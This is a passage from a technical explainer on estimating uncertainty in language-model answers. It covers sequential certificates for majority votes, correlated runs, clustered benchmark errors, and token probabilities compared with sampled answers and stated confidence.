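A second series of bets tests the leader against all the other answers except the runner-up, combined. The program stops when both amounts reach $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. An answer that is more likely than the runner-up and more likely than all the rest combined must be the most likely one, so the program doesn't need a separate test for every possible answer.

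For unanimous answers the formula reduces to $(2^{s+1}-1)/(s+1)$, which is 18.1 after six wins and 31.9 after seven. If the program skips the first run, when there is no leader to bet on, it stops after eight identical answers at an error rate of 5%. This certifies that the answer is the model's most likely one, but the model could still give something else in up to 31% of runs, by the same calculation as before. The bird answers don't come close to certification. Even with six wins and two losses, the first bet has reached only 1.8.

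The number of runs needed depends mainly on the gap between the top two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 5%, this is about 22 runs if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, 150 if they are 0.6 and 0.4, and 15,000 if they are 0.51 and 0.49. A near-tie is therefore practically impossible to certify, so the program needs a maximum number of runs.

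Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the certificate on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with an error rate of 10%. The table gives the average number of runs used and the accuracy of the majority answer. The figures in brackets are the accuracy from using every permitted run.

| Maximum runs | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: runs | Accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 61.6% (61.6%) | 9.9 | 36.0% (36.0%) |
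| 50 | 39.3 | 61.8% (62.2%) | 45.6 | 37.6% (37.6%) |
| 100 | 74.9 | 62.2% (62.2%) | 86.5 | 36.8% (36.6%) |

They call the savings substantial, but there are almost none with a maximum of ten runs, and with a maximum of 100 they are 25% for the larger model and 14% for the smaller. Accuracy also barely changes between 10 and 100 runs, so ten runs without a certificate would have been a much better choice for someone who only wants the majority answer. Training the models to give more concentrated answers reduced the average number of runs under the 100-run maximum to 67.2 and 61.2.

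The second bet is a weakness when a model gives many different answers. An answer with a probability of 24% may be far more likely than any other single answer, yet much less likely than all the others combined. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) simulated a moderately spread-out distribution meant to resemble real model answers. The Martingale Majority Certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 runs, while their own method, CITE, succeeded in 93% within 512 runs.

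CITE replaces the second bet with a check for answers that haven't appeared yet. It computes a lower limit on the probability of the chosen answer and an upper limit on the probability of any unseen one. It stops only if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit and the chosen answer has also beaten the runner-up. After ten runs, with an error rate of 5%, the upper limit is still about 40%. This is higher than the earlier 26% because it has to hold for every unseen answer and at every possible stopping time, using only a third of the permitted error. CITE also requires users to name the answer they want to certify before sampling, for instance by using a separate set of runs to choose it.

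On real models, CITE's advantage over the older method depends on how varied the answers are. With 1,024 runs on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 distinct answers per problem, Ota and colleagues certified about twice as many answers with CITE as with the older method. On emergency-room decisions with few options, the two methods were within about 5 percentage points of each other, and CITE certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's answers after an average of about 12 runs.

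The proof behind the Martingale Majority Certificate also has a small gap. It covers cases where the leader is no more likely than its rival in every round, but the lead can change, and money won by betting on one leader carries over to the next. This doesn't seem to matter much, since the false certification rate in simulations by Ota and colleagues never exceeded 1.4%, when the permitted rate was 5%.

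When the top two answers are nearly tied, it may be better to stop early without choosing one than to draw every allowed sample. *BARS* (2026) tracks the observed gap between the top two answers and can stop without naming a winner if the gap stays too small. One version has a guaranteed error rate, but the experiments on language models use a more practical version without that guarantee. Any stopping rule is also open to abuse if the company selling the answers applies it. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider could generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary under the rule.

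## Which answers and questions are independent

The standard errors, intervals and stopping rules described so far assume that the answers to a question are independent draws from one fixed answer distribution. Every run must have the same probability of giving each answer, and the result of one run must not affect another. In symbols,

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_T(a_i \mid x)$$

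When runs are positively correlated, the answers contain less information than their number suggests. Let $p$ be the probability of a particular answer, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two runs in whether they give it. The variance of that answer's share is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

With ten runs and a correlation of only 0.1, the bracket is 1.9, so the ten answers carry about as much information as five independent ones. The bootstrap and the jackknife can't detect this because both treat the stored answers as independent draws.

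### How repeated answers become dependent

Some services store a response and return it again when the same request arrives. If every response is returned twice, ten answers contain only five independent draws, and the standard error for a true share of 0.7 is 0.205 instead of 0.145. Reusing the model's computations for the prompt doesn't cause this problem, because the model still draws new tokens each time.

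Random seeds can cause the same problem. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Two runs with the same seed, prompt and settings will normally produce the same text, so a program that resets the seed to the same value before every call can get ten identical answers from a very uncertain model. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* mentions both caching and shared randomness, and suggests modelling correlated calls with a coefficient like $r$.

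A provider may also update the model partway through the runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) treats a new model or checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) as a different experiment. Suppose an update after five of ten runs lowers the probability of the answer "7" from 0.9 to 0.5. The share of 7s will average 0.7, which is wrong for both versions. The standard error does not reveal the update, because its true value is 0.13, slightly less than the usual formula gives for a share of 0.7.

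Changing the prompt between runs is harmless if the wording for each run is chosen at random in the same way. In one of Liu's experiments, the wording for each call was chosen from the same eight options with fixed probabilities, so every call had the same answer distribution, a mixture over the eight wordings.

Asking for several answers in one conversation is probably the worst mistake, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. Suppose a model gives ten answers in one conversation, and the first is Sydney with probability 0.6. Each later answer is Sydney with probability 0.9 if the previous answer was Sydney, and 0.15 if it was Canberra. Each answer still has a 60% chance of being Sydney, but all ten agree 33% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten separate runs. The share of Sydney answers is only about as precise as it would be from two separate runs. If the model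 instead tended not to repeat its previous answer, its answers would look too varied.

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, avoided this by making a fresh call for each of 30 repeats. Each call asked for 25 investment decisions. These could easily influence one another, so the researchers treated each set of 25 as one observation. All 30 repeats used the same history of a customer's past choices, so their spread measures how much the model's advice varies for that history, but not how much it would change with another history from the same customer.

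### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should always produce the same text, but hosted models often vary. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

The job-search company Indeed measured this variation in a 2026 post on its engineering blog. It ran five small open models five times each at temperature 0 on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It compared a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning with one asking for a direct answer. For Qwen 3 8B in mathematics, the difference in accuracy was −1.0 points, and averaging five runs shrank its confidence interval to 46% of the width from a single run. If all the uncertainty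 had come from run-to-run noise, the interval would have shrunk to 45%, so almost none came from the choice of questions. For Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy differed by 42 points between the prompts, averaging five runs only shrank the interval to 97% of its single-run width.

Indeed used a service that can send requests to different hosting companies, and did not fix which one answered. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences between hosts, and answers from a single host might vary less.

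Disagreement at temperature 0 shows how sensitive the model's top choice is to small numerical changes, so it is a poor substitute for sampling from the answer distribution at a higher temperature. In *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) took majority votes over five runs at temperatures 0 and 0.5, and described temperature 0 as deterministic. Five deterministic runs would always agree, so voting over them would be pointless. Any disagreement at temperature 0 would come from the computing system, and runs sent at the same moment may agree more than runs sent on different days.

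### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 observations

Even if a model's runs on any fixed question are independent, its answers to the same question are correlated when the question is picked at random from a benchmark, because questions differ in difficulty. If the first answer is right, the question is probably an easy one, so the second answer is more likely to be right too.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. Let $q$ be a model's probability of answering a given question correctly. With $m$ questions and $n$ answers to each, the average score has variance

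$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{n}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the answers. In Miller's example, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is 1/12 and the average of $q(1-q)$ is 1/6. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, the variance is $(1/12 + (1/6)/10)/100 = 0.001$, and the standard error is 3.2 percentage points.

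Pooling the answers as 1,000 separate observations would give a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 points. This is half the correct value, so the 95% interval would contain the true accuracy only about 67% of the time. The correlation formula gives the same factor of 2. Two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3 in this example, so the bracket is 1 + 9/3 = 4, and its square root is 2. The correct method is to average the ten answers to each question and treat the 100 averages as the data.

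Each extra answer per question reduces the standard error by less than the one before. For 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one answer each, 3.2 with ten and 2.9 with an unlimited number. With 200 questions and ten answers each, it would be 2.2.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness. If the questions in the example are true-or-false, greedy decoding turns every $q$ above one half into 1 and every $q$ below it into 0. $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ then triples to 1/4, and the standard error stays at 5.0 points however many times the model runs. Greedy decoding can also change the score. If $q$ ranges from 1/3 to 1, the expected accuracy rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% with greedy decoding.

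### Resampling answers, questions or both

A bootstrap can resample the answers, the questions or both, and each choice gives an interval for a different quantity. The table shows the approximate standard errors for Miller's example with 100 questions and ten answers per question.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Standard error | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers, ignoring questions | 1.6 points | Nothing useful |
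| Answers within each question | 1.2 points | Accuracy on these 100 questions |
| Questions, keeping all ten answers | 3.2 points | Accuracy on similar new questions |
| Questions, then answers within them | 3.4 points | The same, but too wide |

The pooled figure understates the standard error for new questions and overstates it for these 100, where the true value is 1.3 points. Resampling questions and then answers counts some of the noise twice. Random variation in the answers already contributes to the differences between the questions' averages, so resampling the questions alone includes it.

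Indeed tested five such strategies in a simulation. Its imaginary model assigned one of four labels to each input and was right 70% of the time. For each setting, the simulation created 2,000 datasets, drew 5,000 bootstrap samples from each, and counted how often the 95% interval contained 70%. These are the results for 200 questions, with five answers each except in the first row:

| Strategy | Coverage | Average width |
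|---|---|---|
| One answer per question, resample questions | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Resample questions, draw one of five answers | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Resample questions with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Resample questions, then answers | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Take the majority answer, resample questions | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Keeping all five answers together gave the narrowest interval with the right coverage. Drawing one of the five wastes data, because the interval is centred on the average of five runs but is as wide as the uncertainty of a single run. The majority strategy failed because a vote has a different accuracy from a single answer. If each answer to a two-way question has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. An interval based on votes might still suit a product that uses votes.

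The method is sound, and the interval widths closely match the variance formula. However, the simulated questions were nearly all equally difficult, with a correlation of only about 0.025 between answers to the same question. This makes repeated answers look much more useful than they usually are. It also exaggerates how much resampling both levels widens the interval, which was 31% in the simulation but would be only about 7% in Miller's example.

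Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, and Indeed's results support this. Intervals from the ordinary formula, applied to each question's average, had 94.7% coverage and almost the same width as the bootstrap's.

### Questions that share a passage, template or image

Questions can also be correlated with one another. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up each group's deviations from the average score before squaring them:

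$$SE_{clustered}=\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $D_c$ is the sum of the deviations in group $c$. If questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up, and accounting for the groups raises the standard error. With Anthropic's models, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, where each of 250 mathematics problems appears in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

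The bootstrap equivalent is to resample whole groups. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* shows how much the choice of group matters for vision-language models. Its benchmark has 3,402 questions about the attributes of objects in crowded images, often with several questions about one object and several objects in one image. The table gives the accuracies of three of the models tested, with 95% intervals from resampling questions, objects or images.

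| Model | Accuracy | By question | By object | By image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5% | 45.8–49.2 | 45.6–49.4 | 44.9–50.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 44.3% | 42.5–46.1 | 42.2–46.5 | 39.0–51.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 30.7% | 26.8–35.2 | 28.9–33.1 | 29.1–32.2 |

Resampling larger units generally made the intervals 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide. For InternVL3-38B, resampling images made the interval more than three times as wide. The image-level intervals for Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B overlap almost completely, although the question-level intervals alone might suggest that Qwen3-VL-32B is clearly better. A fairer comparison would resample images and calculate the difference between the two models each time, since both saw the same images.

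GPT-5's interval became narrower instead. Its question-level interval is 8 points wide, but 3,402 independent questions should give a width of about 3 points at that accuracy. The most likely explanation is a smaller set of answers or an error, so this row is not good evidence that clustering can be ignored.

None of these corrections works well with very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that clustered standard errors also gave intervals with the wrong coverage. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy.

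*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how unreliable a score can be when its problems come from few sources. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of each of its grade-school problem templates. Over repeated selections of 100 problems, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten from each of ten templates. A bootstrap of whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with tasks from two code repositories and never with tasks from one. Every resample of a single repository is the same, so the interval has zero width, as it does with ten identical answers.

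Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation within groups from other data. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with different questions gave a correlation of 0.74. For groups of ten, this means multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, which raises it from about 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. With this correction, intervals for the concentrated selections in both benchmarks had coverage of 93% to 98%. The correction failed for a harder measure, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell to 76% with ten templates.

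### Dividing a budget between questions and answers

For a fixed number of calls, the best way to estimate accuracy is to ask as many different questions as possible, once each. This is not true of inconsistency, the probability of a model's less likely answer to a two-way question. A single answer always agrees with itself, so estimating inconsistency requires several answers per question. Nowak proves that with $m$ questions and $n$ answers to each, the squared error in the estimated average inconsistency is on average at most

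$$\frac{1}{8m}+\frac{1}{\pi n}+\frac{1}{2mn}$$

The first term comes from having a limited sample of questions. The second comes from the bias that makes small sets of answers look too consistent, and the third from the remaining random error in the answers. More questions can't reduce the second term, because the bias has the same direction for every question. For a budget of $B$ calls, the bound is smallest when

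$$m=\sqrt{\frac{\pi B}{8}},\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{8B}{\pi}}$$

A limit of 1,000 calls would therefore allow about 20 questions with 50 answers each. For this design, the typical error is at most 11 points. Actual errors can be much smaller, and a different split of the calls may be better. The next table uses the assumption from Miller's example that the probability of one of the two answers is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

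| Questions × answers | Typical error in inconsistency | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 25 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 × 10 | 2.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 × 20 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 × 50 | 3.3 points | 6.6 points |

The bound leads to too many answers per question here because it is based on the largest possible bias, which occurs when the model's answers are evenly split on every question. Real models' answers are often nearly unanimous, so even fewer answers per question are probably enough. A user could instead measure pair agreement, which avoids the bias and requires only two answers per question.

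### What two answers per question reveal about larger votes

Liu shows that two answers per question can also be used to calculate a limit on how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. The method applies to two-way decisions and requires questions with known correct answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the others, voting can't help. If it has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a vote of three is right 78% of the time. One answer per question can't distinguish these cases, but two can, because they never disagree in the first case and disagree 42% of the time in the second.

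Let $\mu$ be the average accuracy and $\nu$ the chance that both answers to a question are right. These are the averages of $q$ and $q^2$ over the questions. A vote of three is right with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, so the only missing quantity is the average of $q^3$. Liu works out its smallest and largest possible values, which give exact limits on the accuracy of the vote:

$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\;\le\; V_3 \;\le\; 3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}$$

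The lower limit is above $\mu$ exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

Liu tested this by asking Llama 3.1-8B, at temperature 2, whether two questions from a website meant the same thing. In 6,144 pairs of answers, both were right in 2,868, one was right in 2,310 and neither was right in 966. Since 2,310 is more than twice 966, a vote of three should help. A single answer was right 65.5% of the time, and by the formula a vote would be right between 67.2% and 73.5% of the time. After allowing for sampling error, the guaranteed gain was 0.7 points. With a third answer to 1,024 of the questions, the actual gain was 3.2 points.

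The same method can show that voting isn't worth the money. Voting over three answers can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two answers disagree. In another task, two answers from Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.2 disagreed on only 0.6% of questions, so voting could raise accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.5 after allowing for sampling error and the 18 settings tested.

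Two answers give much less information about very large votes. For the Llama example, Liu's formulas allow an accuracy anywhere from 39% to 100% with unlimited votes. Accuracy would fall to 39% if the model were right slightly less than half the time on 61% of questions and 90% of the time on the rest. Large votes would then almost certainly be wrong on that 61%, because the model leans slightly towards the wrong answer on those questions.

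The calculation also requires the two answers to come from separate runs. Liu simulated a faulty cache on 128 mathematics problems by recording each fresh answer three times. The first two recorded answers then always agreed, so the limits shrank to a single value, which would mean that voting changes nothing. But the measured accuracy of larger votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points.

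## Confidence from token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so even one run contains some information about its uncertainty. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra compute, whereas sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much as sampling one. The probabilities can replace repeated sampling when the answer is a single token, but they don't measure the same thing as repeated sampling when the answer is longer or follows a reasoning trace.

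### Four scores from a single run

The sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, used its negative logarithm as a measure of uncertainty:

$$U = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Every token with a probability below 1 adds to the sum, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

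$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this number.

Suppose a model is counting the birds in a photograph. The first word of its answer is "Seven" with probability 0.35, "There" with probability 0.50, and some other number with probability 0.15. After "There are", the next word is "seven" with probability 0.70. The table compares two possible answers, and the last probability in each row is for the marker that ends the text.

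| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven" | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.561 |
| "There are seven birds in the photograph" | 0.50, 1.00, 0.70, 0.95, 0.60, 1.00, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.757 |

The short answer is almost three times as probable as the long one, but its length-normalised score is lower because the long answer contains many predictable words that raise its average. Both answers mean seven. None of the four scores equals the model's total probability of answering seven in any wording, which is 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.70.

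Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position it computes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, and then it averages over positions:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the alternatives to "seven" in the long answer are "eight" at 0.2 and "six" at 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.802 nats, the same as for the ten sampled bird answers. Averaging over eight tokens reduces its contribution to 0.10. The choice between "in" and some other continuation counts just as much, although it has nothing to do with the number of birds.

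The fourth score is the probability the model assigns to an answer option, such as a letter or a digit, at the point where it gives its answer. A vocabulary often has several tokens for the same option, such as "7" with and without a space in front, so *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) adds the probabilities of all accepted versions. If "7" has a probability of 0.62 and the version with a space has 0.08, the option's probability is 0.70.

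### When one run can replace many samples

Suppose the model has to answer the bird question with a single digit, without reasoning first, and it samples at temperature 1. The probability of the token "7" is then also the probability of 7 in the answer distribution. If it is 0.7, one run gives exactly that number, while the share of 7s among sampled answers is only a noisy estimate of it. For a standard error of 0.05, the number of samples would have to be

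$$n=\frac{0.7\times0.3}{0.05^2}=84$$

and for a standard error of 0.01 it would have to be 2,100. The single run has no sampling error at all, but it is no better at showing whether seven is the right count.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* lists several reasons why token probabilities may not match the frequencies of sampled answers. A provider's programming interface (API) may return only the most probable tokens and leave out some versions of the answer. It may rescale the probabilities so that the displayed tokens add up to one. It may also choose tokens by a rule that the reported probabilities don't reflect. For example, if 7 has a probability of 0.70 and the other two digits have 0.2 and 0.1, the share of 7s would approach 0.81 when sampling at temperature 0.7, but an API that reports probabilities for temperature 1 would still show 0.70. In such cases, the paper counts answers instead.

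Reported probabilities can also differ slightly between identical calls, for the same reasons that answers differ at temperature 0. The paper averages them over $K$ calls and subtracts a margin to get a cautious lower limit:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2K}}$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted chance of error. With ten calls and $\eta$ = 5%, the margin is 0.39, which would lower an estimate of 0.70 to 0.31. It is this wide because it has to hold for any numbers between 0 and 1, however much they vary. If the ten reported values are nearly identical, the ordinary standard error of their mean will give a much narrower range, though without the same guarantee.

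### One answer in many wordings

The two signals diverge when the model can phrase an answer in more than one way. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, point out that a model may assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, and a single run gives only one of those probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* gives the example of an opinion question where all the answers take the same side but the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning avoids this problem if the grouping is correct.

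Some methods try to avoid this problem with a single run by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. In the long bird answer, a weight of 1 on "seven" and 0 on everything else gives 0.70, the correct value. The same rule gives 0.35 for the short answer, because some of the probability for the first position went to "There" instead of "Seven". Weighting removes the effect of filler words in the chosen answer, but it can't add the probability of other sentences the model might have written.

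### Answers reached through reasoning

Reasoning causes a larger difference. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the token probability of "Sydney" was 0.9 after half of the model's traces and 0.3 after the other half, so its overall probability was 0.60. A single trace gives only one of the two token probabilities, which is correct but conditional on that trace. The same is true of a vision-language model that reasons about an image before it answers.

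*Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the question from uncertainty given one trace. The first covers everything the model might have written, and repeated sampling estimates it. The second is about whether a particular trace and its answer are reliable, and someone deciding whether to accept a worked solution may well want this one.

Averaging the token probability over several traces estimates the overall 0.60 more precisely than counting answers does. A single sampled answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The token probability is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.09. With ten traces, the standard error is 0.095 instead of 0.155. In practice the gain is probably often much smaller, because in many traces the result appears before the final answer. The answer token then has a probability close to 1, so the average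 hardly differs from a plain count.

A score can also cover the whole trace, not just the answer. The raw product of the token probabilities is then far too small to use as a probability that the answer is right. In a trace of 1,000 tokens where 990 have a probability of 0.99 and ten have 0.5, the product is about 5 in 100 million. The length-normalised score is 0.983, even though the ten uncertain tokens may be the ones that determine the answer.

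Li and colleagues tested such scores on eight Qwen and Gemma models and four sets of mathematics problems. The average calibration error was 39.3% for the length-normalised probability, 42.4% for the plain mean of the token probabilities and 32.7% for a score based on token entropy. However, for Qwen2.5-7B, the error of the plain mean was nearly the same on MATH-500 (45.3%), where the model was right 76.1% of the time, as on AIME24 (44.7%), where it was right 12.6% of the time. A steady confidence of about 95% would have produced errors of roughly 19% and 82%. The most likely explanation is that the calculation used equal numbers of right and wrong traces, in which case 95% confidence gives an error of 45% on any dataset. The scores are clearly overconfident, but errors in ordinary use could be much smaller or much larger.

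Li and colleagues also looked at an earlier method that selects the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing those probabilities with a constant generally improved calibration, which suggests that the method's confidence was useful mainly because it reflected the number of selected tokens. Li and colleagues' own method only counts the tokens where two models strongly disagree about what should come next. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. The average calibration error was 13.0%, a large improvement, but a constant confidence of 50% would have no calibration error on a balanced set, where half the answers are correct.

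### Cost and access

Token probabilities require only one run and almost no further computation. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that repeated sampling can approximate them when a provider hides them, but loses the efficiency of a single pass. Token probabilities are always available from open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines, but access to them from commercial models has become worse.

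| Models | Token probabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Available for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but deprecated on reasoning endpoints |
| Google | Available for Gemini 2.5 Pro, withdrawn in the Gemini 3 series |
| Anthropic | Never available for Claude |
| Open-weight models run locally | Fully available |

Most of this comes from *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, September 2026), which compared models from all three companies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (June 2026) reports the same about Google and Anthropic, and is the source for the restriction on OpenAI's reasoning endpoints. It also notes that no leading API gives access to a model's internal activations.

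Other accounts differ on which models provide token probabilities. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, give GPT as an example of a model without them, which fits the reasoning endpoints but not the models Hsiao used. In January, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) still got them for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, although the ordinary Gemini API did not provide them. Access therefore depends on the service as well as the model, and it can disappear with a new release. A system built on token probabilities should probably have a version that works with sampled answers alone.

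### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A third option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and needs only one run. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer letter. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination and asked for only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives AUROC for five of the models.

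| Model | Stated confidence | Answer-letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The letter probability did better than stated confidence for all nine models. One reason is that the models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of five, so right and wrong answers often had the same score. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and 98% of its answers above the best threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below it. That threshold was chosen using the same questions, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

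Token probabilities were also too high. Their median was between 93% and 100% for every model, while accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. For GPT-4o, the letter probability and stated confidence had similar Brier scores (0.09 and 0.10), so the letter probability's advantage was much more in ranking answers than in calibration. Discrimination was also weaker on questions from mainland China, where the letter probability had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini.

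This experiment is close to the ideal case for token probabilities because the answer is one letter and the model does no reasoning first. Sampling the letter many times at temperature 1 would have produced almost the same scores but used far more compute.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Hsiao had models judge the quality of summaries and compared their stated confidence with a score calculated from the token probabilities of a rating. For the GPT-5 models, stated confidence was less affected by how subjective the task was, and its match with expert ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The prompt for stated confidence warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue for both verdicts before deciding. The token-based score came from a different prompt without that debate, so some of the improvement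 may have come from the debate rather than from the way the model expressed its confidence.

### Direct comparisons with repeated answers

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared sequence probability with repeated answers on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at temperature 0.7. For the repeated answers, they sampled five per question and used the average similarity of all pairs as the confidence score. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second.

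| Dataset | Stated confidence | Similarity of five answers | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 / 0.183 | – | 0.673 / 0.203 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.758 / 0.149 | 0.836 / 0.122 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.793 / 0.134 | 0.841 / 0.147 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 / 0.335 | – | 0.838 / 0.104 |

Sequence probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other two methods on every dataset. The comparison with the two sampling results is not perfectly fair, because the methods scored different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers were right in the sequence-probability test and 51% in the sampling test. The SQuAD test of sequence probability included only about 34 wrong answers, so its AUROC is fairly imprecise.

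The calibration errors of sequence probability are less informative than they appear, because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the scores within each dataset. After cutting off the most extreme 2%, they gave the most certain answer a 1 and the least certain a 0, so an answer's confidence depends on which other questions are in the set. On BoolQ, the average rescaled confidence was 58.7% and accuracy was 79.0%. The difference equals the calibration error of 0.203, and it may result more from the rescaling than from the model's behavior.

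Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a larger comparison of 21 methods. They combined seven measures of performance over three datasets. Two agreement methods, Deg and EigV, came first overall, followed by sequence probability. Deg measures the average similarity between sampled answers, and EigV uses the same similarities to estimate how many distinct meanings there are. All the models with accessible token probabilities were small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

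The overall ranking conceals large differences between these models. The next table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for answers without reasoning.

| Model | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
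| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.590 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

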